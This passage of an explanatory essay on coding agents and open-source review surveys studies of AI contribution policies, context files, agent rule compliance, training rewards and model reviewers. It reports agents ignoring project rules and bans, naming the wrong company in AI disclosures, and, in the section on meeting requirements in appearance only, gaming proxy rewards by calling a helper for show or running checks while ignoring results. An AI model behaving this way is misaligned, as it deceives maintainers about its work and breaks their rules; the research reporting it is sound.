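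The 25% slop figure also needs care because nobody counted the pull requests. It averages the guesses of 111 respondents, as Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report*. The foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the work. Maintainers who feel overwhelmed may have been more likely to answer. The comparison between large and small projects is more useful than the 25% figure, because most of these problems affect both groups.

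### Two kinds of project policy

Of the 119 people who answered the foundation's question about rules, 35% said their project had a formal policy permitting AI use, 10% said their project banned AI contributions, and the rest had no policy yet. A study by Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

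Fedora and DataFusion belong to this permissive majority, but the game engine Godot does not. Godot (2026) announced that humans must write all substantial code, with AI limited to menial jobs such as code completion. Contributors must disclose even that use, and must not use AI to write their messages to maintainers. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests also needs permission before adding a feature or doing a major refactor. Under these rules, Godot's maintainers could reject Patch A from an agent even if they would accept the same line from a person.

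Godot's main argument is that volunteers have less reason to review patches if their advice only goes into a machine. Reviewing is tedious, and they give up their free time for it partly because their advice may help a newcomer become a future maintainer. This argument is strongest against contributors who paste review comments into a chatbot, because someone who used an agent but reads and understands the feedback can still learn from it.

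### Stated attitudes and actual decisions

Reviewers may not handle real pull requests the way they say they would in a survey. For example, only 12.6% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. Yet aggressive closing is the most common countermeasure in project policies, according to another study they cite. Reviewers may be more lenient than their projects, or they may want to appear more lenient when surveyed.

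Experiments that vary only the label on a piece of code give a more direct test of bias. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, which were randomly labelled as written with or without AI, and by a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label made no detectable difference. On a standardised scale, it changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). A senior title raised ratings of competence by 0.18 and of the code by 0.15.

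This is consistent with the survey, in which respondents said whether they would accept a change *without further explanation*. A reviewer may think two pieces of code equally good but still want to know whether anyone checked the AI's version. In the experiment, a named human author had used AI as a tool, so somebody was accountable. Almost all the engineers used AI themselves, and some may not have noticed the label.

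Other experiments have mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and colleagues, in which an AI label had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted a revision. In an older study by Huang and colleagues, students accepted patches less often if they were labeled as machine-written. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a large Chinese technology company, where engineers who had used AI got lower competence ratings, but only from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

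Some maintainers refuse patches because of where they came from. Raskin and colleagues found cases of maintainers rejecting AI contributions on principle. De Icaza's team sent Godot a small fix that it had already tested in production, and disclosed that AI had helped. Godot rejected the fix under the policy. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports signs that maintainers may reject agents' pull requests faster than others. This could be because of prejudice or because bad patches are easy to recognise. Rejections based on a patch's origin reflect a project's rules or its maintainers' attitudes, and should not count as evidence that the code was bad.

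### Whether it is fair to judge the sender

Lamb used to review every newcomer's pull request carefully, believing that the effort of opening one deserved a response. That became impossible as the number of pull requests grew, and longtime contributors sometimes waited weeks for a reply. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, patches that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old. These are reasonable signs that a review will be worthwhile, since a user can tell whether a change helps and a past contributor has already shown a willingness to revise.

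Newcomers with good patches lose out, because they cannot build a record if nobody reviews their work. Lamb admits this, but expects motivated people to find a way. Some evidence suggests that occasional contributors are doing worse. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate by Afroz and colleagues that the merge rate of one-time contributors is now 18% lower than it would otherwise have been, although worse patches could explain part of the drop.

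Information about the sender can also distort a reviewer's view of the code, as job titles did at Microsoft. Butler and colleagues mention an earlier study of GitHub in which projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when the author's gender was hidden, and less often when it was visible. Rules about AI use are also a problem because they depend on honesty. De Icaza argues that Godot's policy punishes people who disclose their tools and encourages others to keep quiet, and that useful fixes stay in private copies of the project.

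Many of the surveyed reviewers take a position between these two. They consider stricter treatment fair if it responds to missing evidence or effort, and would judge newcomers by how they behave in the current review. This seems fairer than relying on reputation, because any newcomer can explain a patch and answer questions about it. But a maintainer has to start a review to see how someone behaves in it, while checking an account's age takes seconds. DataFusion has 500 pull requests waiting and lacks the time for those reviews.

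A limit on open pull requests avoids part of this conflict, since it applies to all outsiders whatever tools they use and lets them decide which patches to send. It may become less neutral, because GitHub plans to let projects automatically exempt people who have an older account, belong to a particular organisation or have already had a pull request merged in the project.

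## Attempts to teach agents a project's requirements

A coding agent usually starts each task with no record of the last one, so a maintainer may have to repeat advice that a human contributor would probably remember, such as a review note about `trim`. Developers have tried to avoid this by writing the requirements down for the agent, having it study the project's past changes, and training the underlying model.

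### Context files

A context file is a file of written instructions for agents that developers keep in the repository, usually under a name such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Most agents load it automatically at the start of a session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, according to a count that Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) cite in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. A context file for the invented date library might contain these lines:

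```
- Remove spaces with trim. Do not write new text-cleaning helpers.
- Never rename a public argument.
- Raise ValueError for unreadable input. Do not return None.
- When you fix a bug, look for it in neighbouring functions.
```

An agent that followed them would avoid most of Patch B's faults and notice that `parse_time` has the same bug. But somebody has to think of each line first, and most maintainers would think of the second line only after a patch had renamed an argument.

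### Effects on test results

Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with one that a language model had generated from the repository. On the new tasks, each agent also made a third attempt with the developers' file.

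The generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences is statistically significant. The generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%, because the agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed the tests in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculated that it would have missed a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time. Khatri also read the failed attempts that came closest to passing. They failed because the agents lacked skill, which led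 to errors such as a bug in an otherwise complete optimization, and no fact about the project would have fixed them.

Both experiments judged success only by whether the tests passed, so neither measured whether context files help with unwritten requirements. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite each new task as a detailed description of the expected behaviour and interfaces, and they adjusted the tests to accept any correct implementation. These changes make the tasks a fair test of programming ability, but they leave little for a context file to add.

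The agents did act on some of what they read. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. In one of Khatri's projects, the context file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it, though Khatri noticed this only afterwards and in a handful of tasks.

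### Whether agents find and follow written rules

Instead of a special file, an agent could read the rules that a project publishes for human contributors. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested this with 823 mandatory policies from the documentation of the 12 SWE-bench projects. For each policy, they wrote a small program that checks whether the policy applies to what an agent did and, if so, whether the agent complied. One program checks SymPy's rule that the first line of a commit message may have at most 71 characters. Two experienced annotators accepted 87% of the programs they sampled.

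The agents received links to the policies and were told to look at them before starting. They searched for the policies in only 28.9% of runs and broke 43.1% of the policies that applied. When Dang and colleagues put all of a project's policies into one local file, compliance rose by an average of 8.75 percentage points, which implies that the agents still broke about a third of the applicable policies.

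About half of the breaches happened while the agent was working, for example when it ran the tests incorrectly. A maintainer who saw only the finished patch might not object to these, so the 43.1% is not an estimate of how many patches a project would reject.

Only 12 of the 823 policies closely resembled a policy from another project, and some contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another Python web framework, prohibits one.

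Without an instruction to look, agents hardly ever find such rules. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents issues from 49 projects with rules about AI contributions. Some rules require contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks, and others ban AI contributions or reserve a step for a human. Leaving aside projects whose rule was already in a file that agents load automatically, the agents opened the relevant policy in 12 of 347 runs. The researchers then tried quoting the rule in the context file. In a separate condition, they let the agent finish, and if it had broken the rule, sent one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table shows how often the agents complied with the two kinds of rule that ask for an extra step:

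| Model | Disclosed AI use: no help | Rule quoted | After correction | Ran required checks: no help | Rule quoted | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 20% | 81% | 54% | 46% | 97% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 60% | 55% | 4% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 76% | 96% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 77% | 97% | 42% | 42% | 90% |

Quoting the rule greatly increased disclosure for three of the four models but had almost no effect on whether they ran the required checks. Each figure comes from 30 runs or fewer, so small differences mean little. Bans had the least effect. Even when the context file quoted the ban, three of the models never declined to contribute, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs. A ban conflicts with the user's request for a patch.

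*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied real work, unlike the controlled experiments above. It compared context files from 268 repositories with 6,541 commits that agents made while those files were in effect. A language model wrote a script to check compliance with each instruction that leaves a trace in the code or commit message. An instruction such as "run the linter" leaves no such trace, so the study could not check it.

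The average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%, but few instructions were near it. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, which makes extreme results more likely, but the split remained when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five.

The share of instructions that agents never followed is probably an overestimate. When one researcher checked 94 of the scripts, only 71.3% correctly tested what the instruction asked. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, which would make a script report a breach every time. If all the faulty scripts did this, they would account for about 29 of the 37 percentage points. Other scripts make the opposite error, reporting compliance when they find nothing to check. The study also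 has no comparison with agents that lacked the instructions, which might follow a naming rule simply because the surrounding code does.

Compliance also varied by subject. It averaged 64% for instructions about implementation details, 49% for testing and 38% for architecture, which includes rules about module boundaries. The architecture figure comes from only 40 instructions.

A context file can therefore cover requirements that someone has noticed and can state briefly, such as which helper to call, where to handle errors or how to write a changelog entry. Even then, agents don't always follow them, as happened when SWE-Shield's agents were given their design constraints. Agents also scored low on FrontierCode, although its prompts include the project's written guidelines. A context file is less suited to decisions that depend on the case, such as whether `distinct()` or `Exists()` makes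 the better query, and it cannot list every helper in a large codebase.

### Corrections and questions

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that correcting an agent works better than giving it a rule in a context file. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of runs before a single corrective message and in all of them after it. The agent gets the message when its patch is finished and it has only one thing left to do, whereas it has to divide its attention between a context file and the task. But the message comes from someone who already knows which rule the agent broke. In ordinary review that person is the maintainer, whose time the rule was supposed to save.

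A program can supply some of these corrections. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) generated context files for the 12 SWE-bench projects and turned their rules into automatic checks. With only the context file, 67.0% of an agent's patches broke none of the rules. This rose to 88.3% when the checks also reported each violation and the agent could retry up to five times. The study used the same checks to give the agent feedback and to score its patches, so some of the gain may come from satisfying the checks rather than the rules behind them. The extra demands did not make the agent worse at fixing bugs, since it passed the tests on 57.3% of tasks with the checks and 53.0% without.

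Sharma also tried feedback from a second language model, which compared each patch with the context file. This model approved 50% of the patches revised with its feedback and 29% of the unrevised ones, but the revised patches passed no more tests. It is unclear whether they followed the rules any better. *ContextCov* reports that 151 of the 300 revised patches complied according to the automatic checks, but it gives the same number for those the second model approved, and the same total of violations, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

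An agent could also ask questions before it writes anything. For the date library, one question would settle whether to fix `parse_time` in the same pull request. Yang and colleagues tested a similar behavior with rules that reserve a critical step for a human, so the agent should stop and hand over. Without help, no agent did this in 37 valid runs. After a correction, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, in three of nine runs.

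Even an agent that readily asks questions can ask only about choices it has noticed. If it has overlooked `trim`, it won't know to ask whether to use `trim` or write a new helper. Questions suit requirements that are visibly unclear from the task, such as scope, how long to support an old argument name, or whether a new feature needs an option. Answering them takes a maintainer's time, but usually less than reviewing the wrong patch.

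### Learning from past commits

A project's history contains many requirements that nobody has written down, because each merged change shows what its maintainers accepted. In *Learning to Commit*, Li and colleagues have an agent study this history in a way that resembles a new employee's first weeks. For each past commit, the process is:

1. The agent receives the code as it stood before the commit and a description of the task that leaves out how the human solved it.
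2. It writes its own patch without seeing the human's.
3. It compares the two, looking at which files each changed, which internal functions each used, and how each solved the problem.
4. It adds the lessons to a document of "skills", and corrects or removes earlier lessons that the new example contradicts.

The agent has this document available when it starts a new task. The model itself does not change, so the document is in effect a context file that the agent has written from its own mistakes. Gloaguen and colleagues' generated files came from a single snapshot of the code, which contains `trim` but no record that newcomers tend to overlook it. An agent that has written `_remove_spaces` and then seen the human's one-line fix has a reason to record that `trim` is easy to overlook.

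Li and colleagues tested the method on an internal codebase for reinforcement learning. From 2,738 commits, they selected 24 for the agent to learn from and seven later ones as test tasks. The agent studied the commits one after another, updating a single document, or in parallel, merging the lessons at the end. For each test task, it had lessons from either all 24 commits or only those in the same category of work.

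They measured two kinds of resemblance to the human patch. File overlap is the number of files that both patches changed, divided by the number that either changed. If the human edited two files and the agent edited those two and a third, the overlap is 2/3. Excess length compares the number of lines in the two patches:

excess length = (agent's lines − human's lines) / human's lines

A value of 0 means equal length, and 1 means that the agent's patch is twice as long.

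| How the agent learned | File overlap, with lessons | File overlap, without | Excess length, with lessons | Excess length, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, all commits | 80% | 61% | 0.69 | 1.59 |
| In parallel, same category | 80% | 68% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| In parallel, all commits | 81% | 72% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| One after another, same category | 71% | 71% | 1.22 | 1.13 |

The first row is the headline result, but some of it could be chance. In all four rows, the agent without lessons attempted the same seven tasks under the same conditions, yet its file overlap ranged from 61% to 72% and its excess length from 0.88 to 1.59. The best result looks so good partly because the agent without lessons did unusually poorly in that run. Averaged over all four rows, the lessons raised file overlap from 68% to 78% and reduced excess length from about 1.17 to 0.83, which would still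 be a worthwhile improvement if it held up on more tasks.

On a bug involving shared random numbers, the agent with lessons edited the right file, while the agent without them edited an unrelated one. With only seven tasks, going from 0% to 100% overlap on one of them raises the average by 14 points.

Two language models also compared the patches with and without lessons. In the one setting for which Li and colleagues break down the results, the models preferred the patches with lessons for avoiding redundant code (54% to 41%) and for logic closer to the human's (50% to 25%), but preferred those without lessons for scope (41% to 25%) and code style (38% to 27%). The method therefore seems to help most with finding the right place to work and reusing existing code. Scope and code style, two of the requirements that reviewers enforce most visibly, did not improve.

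Resemblance to the human patch is also a doubtful measure of quality. If the human fixed only `parse_date`, an agent that also fixed `parse_time` would score lower for length, even though a maintainer might welcome the extra fix. Li and colleagues report no test results, so it is unclear whether the shorter patches worked as well as the longer ones.

Lessons from commit history can in principle cover most of a project's local requirements, including its helpers, module boundaries, naming and testing habits. They explain the reasons for those requirements less well. A commit shows that the maintainers accepted `Exists()`, but not why reviewers turned down the alternatives, which is what DesignHunter searches review discussions for. The method also needs a history worth imitating. Li and colleagues chose a codebase in which experts had approved every commit, and many projects have no comparable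 history.

### Why rewards from tests do not help

The other approach is to train the model to meet the requirements without consulting a document. However, reinforcement learning that rewards only passing tests gives Patch A and Patch B the same reward.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the `parse_date` bug. One resembles Patch A, five resemble Patch B, and two fail the tests. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the strength of the push towards or away from each attempt depends on its advantage:

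advantage = reward − average reward of the group

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 6/8, or 0.75. Every passing attempt has an advantage of 0.25 and every failing one −0.75. Training reinforces the six passing attempts equally, and since five of them look like Patch B, it mostly reinforces the style the model already produced most often. If all eight had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task, even if its patches were untidy.

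Rewarding an agent for passing tests may indirectly encourage tidy patches, because a sprawling patch has more places to go wrong. But it can also encourage needless code. An unnecessary error check doesn't lower the reward if the tests never trigger it, and it occasionally prevents a crash that would have made a test fail. A developer who wants tidy patches therefore has to include tidiness in the reward.

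### What a training filter can leave out

Training on examples has a similar problem if the developer selects them only because the code works. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes a training set built from chains of related pull requests in nine projects, including the Python libraries NumPy and SciPy. GLM-4.6 attempted each chain, and a copy of the same model then judged each patch against the one the project had merged. Only attempts that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, after up to three rounds of revision, went into the training set. The final set has only 239 examples, and training on them raised GLM-4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 63.2%.

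In a separate comparison, a model trained on unfiltered attempts scored 9.0% on SWE-bench, while one trained on filtered attempts scored 61.8%, so the filtering criteria in the judge's prompt strongly affect what the model learns. These criteria mostly concern whether the patch does the same job as the merged one. The prompt lists some differences as acceptable, including different variable names, formatting or code organization, and extra features that the task did not explicitly forbid.

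The judge should still reject Patch B for renaming `fmt`, because the prompt treats a breaking change to a public interface as an error. But if Patch B kept the old name and still raised `ValueError`, while adding its duplicate helper and an unrequested option to turn off the trimming, it would fit the prompt's list of acceptable differences. One line of the prompt asks the judge to consider standard practices and conventions, but the prompt also treats style variations as correct, so the judge has little reason to mark the patch down.

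This tolerance makes sense because the researchers wanted to teach models to keep working on long tasks. A judge that required the human's names and layout would reject many good solutions, as an over-specific test does. But the model then learns to imitate every step of the remaining attempts, including any duplicate helpers and extra options. The raw material came from projects with years of code review, so evidence of what their maintainers want was available, but the filter made little use of it.

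### Rewards for resembling the merged patch

A developer could instead reward an agent's patch for how closely its text matches the merged patch. This doesn't require tests or a runnable copy of the program, so almost any merged pull request can be used for training. Merged patches also meet many unwritten requirements, so an attempt that rewrites a whole function or edits an unrelated file will score lower.

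The drawback is that text can be similar for the wrong reasons. Here are the merged line for `parse_date` and two other ways of fixing the bug:

```python
# Merged patch
return datetime.strptime(trim(text), fmt).date()

# Attempt 1: does not use the helper
return datetime.strptime(text.strip(), fmt).date()

# Attempt 2: uses the helper on a separate line
text = trim(text)
return datetime.strptime(text, fmt).date()
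```

Python's standard `difflib` module calculates the similarity of two texts as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both. With comments excluded, Attempt 1 scores 0.88 and Attempt 2 scores 0.78. Attempt 1 therefore gets the higher reward even though it ignores the project's helper and a maintainer would probably prefer Attempt 2.

A similarity reward also gives every character the same weight, so renaming a public argument, which may break many users' programs, counts for less than adding a long, harmless comment. The reward treats the merged patch as the ideal answer, although METR's maintainers did not always accept golden patches. This kind of reward works best for scope and local idiom and worst for backward compatibility and error handling, where a small difference in the text can matter most.

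### Rewards from rubrics

A rubric can weight each requirement according to its importance. Under the invented rubric for the `parse_date` bug, Patch A scored 90% and Patch B scored zero for breaking a blocker. If these scores were used as rewards for the same eight attempts, the average reward would be 0.9/8, or about 0.11. The attempt that resembles Patch A would have an advantage of about 0.79, and the five that resemble Patch B would each have about −0.11. Training would push the model away from Patch B, which the test-based reward had encouraged.

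A rubric can cover any requirement that its author thinks of, but the labor is hard to scale to training sets, which are much larger than benchmarks. SWE-Smith, one of the sets that *daVinci-Agency* uses for comparison, has 66,000 examples. FrontierCode's maintainers needed 40 hours for each task. At that rate, even a tenth as many tasks as SWE-Smith has would take one person about 130 working years.

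Developers would probably need language models to write rubrics on that scale. A model can list general requirements, such as one purpose per patch, but it would have to find the local ones in the project. It may also invent some, as happened at the Japanese company whose extracted review rules contained reasons no reviewer had given.

### Meta's model for review comments

Companies with a long record of code review can use it as a cheaper source of training data. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to make the changes its reviewers ask for. Each training example pairs a reviewer's comment with the change an engineer made in response.

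Many comments ask for no change, and engineers often address several at once, so annotators sorted the raw pairs of comments and patches. They checked whether each comment called for a change, whether it was clear, and whether the patch did what it asked. They produced about 18,000 good examples, most of them over 14 weeks. The researchers then trained a small model on some of these judgements, and it selected another 46,000 examples in less than a day. They used all 64,000 to train a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, already trained on the company's internal code.

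In one example of the local knowledge this can teach, a reviewer asked an author to set a value for a dictionary key if the key was missing. GPT-4o, the general model that Meta used for comparison, wrote code that worked but called an old PHP function. Meta has moved to its own language, Hack, which has a faster replacement. A model trained on 2,900 examples used the Hack function, and the model trained on 64,000 wrote simpler code using an operator designed for this purpose. All three versions did what the reviewer asked, but only the last also matched the style Meta's engineers prefer.

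On a benchmark of 206 comments, the largest model produced exactly the engineer's patch 68% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. In everyday use, authors applied its patch for 19.7% of the comments that called for a change. Maddila and colleagues report the improvement over GPT-4o in everyday use as 9.2 percentage points in one place and 6.6 in another. The 19.7% probably understates how many of the patches were acceptable, because an author may leave a good patch unused if, for instance, the fix is quicker to type than to check.

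In the first trial, reviewers also took over 5% longer because they stopped to check the suggested patches, even though code authors decided whether to use them. Meta then hid the suggestions from reviewers by default, and the delay disappeared.

The model acts only after a reviewer has found a problem and written the requirement down in a comment. It saves the author work, and may save a round of review if its first answer is right, but it does not show that a model can anticipate the comment. The same data might serve that purpose if a developer trained a model to write the revised version from the start. That model would learn what Meta's reviewers ask for, which may differ from what scikit-learn's reviewers ask for. It would learn nothing about requirements that never come up in review because experienced authors already meet them.

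### Meeting a requirement in appearance only

Any reward is a proxy for what the maintainers want, and training favours whatever raises the reward. If a patch is rewarded for reusing code whenever a search finds the word `trim` in it, the patch can call `trim` and then clean the text again with its own function. An agent in SWE-Shield did much the same with its project's code for minimum and maximum values, even without such a reward.

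In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the test for required checks counts a check as done if the agent ran it, even if it failed. That is reasonable for measuring whether agents obey the rule, but a model trained on it could learn to run the checks and ignore the results. When the researchers asked GPT-5.3-Codex to disclose its use of AI, it often added a disclosure that named the wrong company. Training that rewarded any disclosure would have rewarded these too.

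Rewards from a model judge have the same weakness, but it is harder to notice. A judge that scores patches for clarity may give credit for confident comments and a description that mentions the project's conventions, whether or not the code follows them. Scores would then rise during training without the code improving, and the developers would find out only if someone who knows the project read the code.

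## Attempts to check the unwritten requirements automatically

Anyone who trains an agent with rewards has to score patches without a maintainer, and busy projects would like to filter pull requests before anyone reads them. Deterministic tools, such as linters, apply fixed rules and always give the same answer. Model judges apply criteria written in words. Other questions need a person, because the answer is a decision about the project or a commitment by the contributor. Most requirements have a part that suits each:

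| Requirement | Deterministic tool | Model judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Limits on files and changed lines | Whether each edit serves the task | Whether the project wants the change |
| Naming, formatting, idiom | Formatter, linter | Whether a name is descriptive | Which convention to adopt |
| Reuse | Search for copied code | Whether a new function repeats an existing one | Whether two similar functions should stay separate |
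| Backward compatibility | Comparison of public interfaces | Likely effects of changed behaviour | How much breakage users should bear |
| Error handling and boundaries | Type checker, import rules | Whether the code hides an error | Where errors belong |
| Tests | Run new tests on the old code | Whether they test anything useful | How much testing is enough |
| Same bug elsewhere | Search for an exact pattern | Similar code written differently | Same patch or a separate one |
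| Documentation | Run the examples, look for a changelog file | Whether the text still fits the code | What users need to know |
| Description | Title format | Whether it gives a reason | Whether the author understands the patch and will maintain it |

Products increasingly combine static analysis with language-model review. GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot's code review would supplement its language model with common linters and CodeQL, which searches code for security flaws.

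In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) estimated how much of one team's reviewing a machine could do. Cate had Claude agents study 4,176 comments and summaries by 12 reviewers and turn them into checks. Of the 57 checks, 26 were lint rules or scripts, 11 were style guide rules, 8 were test requirements and 12 were judgement calls for an AI reviewer. The agents set aside another 16 norms because code authors had objected to them at least once, sometimes for good reasons.

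The agents then applied the checks to about 500 recent pull requests, as they stood when the first reviewer saw them. More than half failed at least one. The team's human and AI reviewers had raised 75% of the judgement problems, but only 14% of the missing tests and 10% of the problems a lint rule or script could find. The 75% is probably too high, because the checks came from the same reviewers' comments. Fixed rules seem most useful for the problems reviewers overlook, but it is less clear whether those problems matter. A later bug fix changed the same lines in 20 of the 345 missed problems that Cate could trace, compared with about 17 expected for other new code. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most, too short to reveal code that is slow to maintain.

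### Comparing public interfaces

A tool that compares public interfaces can check part of backward compatibility. For a Python library, it works roughly like this:

1. It lists every function in the last release that other programs may call, leaving out names that start with an underscore, which are private by convention.
2. It records the name and order of each function's parameters, and which ones are optional.
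3. It makes the same list for the patched code.
4. It reports any function or parameter that has disappeared, and any parameter that callers must now supply.

For Patch B, the rewrite of `parse_date`, the report would be:

```
before:    parse_date(text, fmt="%Y-%m-%d")
after:     parse_date(text, date_format="%Y-%m-%d")
BREAKING:  parse_date no longer accepts 'fmt'
```

Unlike the library's tests, which miss this fault, the comparison doesn't depend on anyone having thought to pass `fmt` by name.

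It misses Patch B's other serious fault, returning `None` for an unreadable date, because the parameter list doesn't show what a function returns. If the library declared that `parse_date` returns a date, a type checker would flag the `None`. The author could suppress the error by changing the declaration to "date or None", but an interface tool that also records return types would report that change. Without a declared return type, neither tool would detect the fault.

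Nor can the tool distinguish a careful renaming from a careless one. Suppose the author of Patch B responds to the report with this:

```python
def parse_date(text, date_format="%Y-%m-%d", fmt=None):
```

If the function still uses `fmt` and warns callers that the name will be removed, this is the gradual renaming that scikit-learn asks for. If it accepts `fmt` but ignores it, the accounting program can no longer read any of its day-first dates. Both versions have the same parameter list, so a tool that compares only parameter names accepts both. A tool that also compares positions rejects both, because `fmt` has moved from second place to third.

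### Claude 5.5 models as reviewers

A model judge can detect from the function's body that it ignores `fmt`. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how well three Claude 5.5 models catch faults that tests have missed. They used 90 agent-written patches for Django issues in SWE-bench Verified, all of which passed the benchmark's tests. They labelled 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly using SWE-ABS's stronger tests, and changed 11 labels after rechecking all 90.

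Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The models had the issue and the repository, and could write and run their own tests. They had no access to the internet, the stronger tests or the golden patch. Their instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to mention style or complexity only as feedback. The study therefore covers functional defects and does not show how well the models judge naming or design.

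| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
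| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped every model, although Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without using any thinking tokens, and 6 of them were wrong. Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. About one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong by SWE-ABS's tests. At that rate, a project that merged only the patches Opus accepted at high effort would raise its share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

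The models often found the defect and accepted the patch anyway. In 111 of the 290 cases where a model accepted a wrong patch, its feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong, and in 64 more it named part of that defect.

That decision may often have been defensible. A Claude model examined the labels and judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue did not require the tested behaviour. It judged that the issue clearly required the behaviour for only 6. At high effort, Opus and Sonnet each accepted one of those six, and Haiku accepted two. Six patches are too few for a firm conclusion, and no person checked the classification.

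Knowing the real fix did not seem to help either. Given only the text of an issue, Opus reproduced on average 67% of the lines changed in the real fix, not counting lines already in the issue. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it recalled completely, and 31% for issues whose fix it recalled only partly. It may have compared patches with the fix it remembered instead of checking what they did, though the issues with fully recalled fixes may also have been harder to review.

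### Objections that went beyond the issue

The models rejected correct patches 27 times. In 18 of these cases they pointed to a real defect that the golden patch also has, and in 5 they pointed to a real defect outside the scope of the issue. Shen and colleagues classified 17 of the 27 objections as going beyond the purpose of the change.

A reviewer who rejected Patch A, the one-line fix, because `parse_time` has the same bug would be making this kind of objection. In this study that counts as a mistake, but FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria could require fixing `parse_time` too.

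Two Claude models classified the objections independently, and their agreement on which ones went beyond the purpose was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label half of 50 objections "beyond the purpose." If they chose at random, they would agree on about 25 objections. If they actually agree on 30, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is common. Two coders who each call a random 90% of objections reasonable will agree on about 82% of them, with a kappa of about zero.

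With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.20 runs from 0.01 to 0.42, so the count of 17 is very uncertain. Judges agree much better on narrower questions. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), experts and a model judge assessed whether an AI reviewer's comment and a developer's later change dealt with the same problem. They agreed on 85.6% of decisions, a kappa of 0.71. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 between people and a panel of models on whether a review had found a known bug. Model judges can evidently recognise a problem that someone has already described, but scope discipline depends on the harder question of whether a problem belongs in this patch.

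### Meta's repair agent

Meta puts a model judge between the tests and the human reviewer. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, describe an agent that starts work when a test fails in the company's main code. Its patches go through these checks:

1. Linters and similar tools examine each edit, and the agent corrects what they report.
2. The failing test has to pass.
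3. A version of Llama classifies the patch as acceptable or unacceptable to Meta's engineers, and the system discards the unacceptable ones.
4. CI builds and tests the affected parts of the codebase.
5. An engineer reviews the patch.

The judge is meant to catch patches that pass the test by poor means, for instance by calling an outdated library. Its prompt contains ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. To measure its accuracy, engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches:

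| Engineers' label | Judge discarded | Judge let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 72 | 115 | 187 |
| Acceptable | 11 | 46 | 57 |

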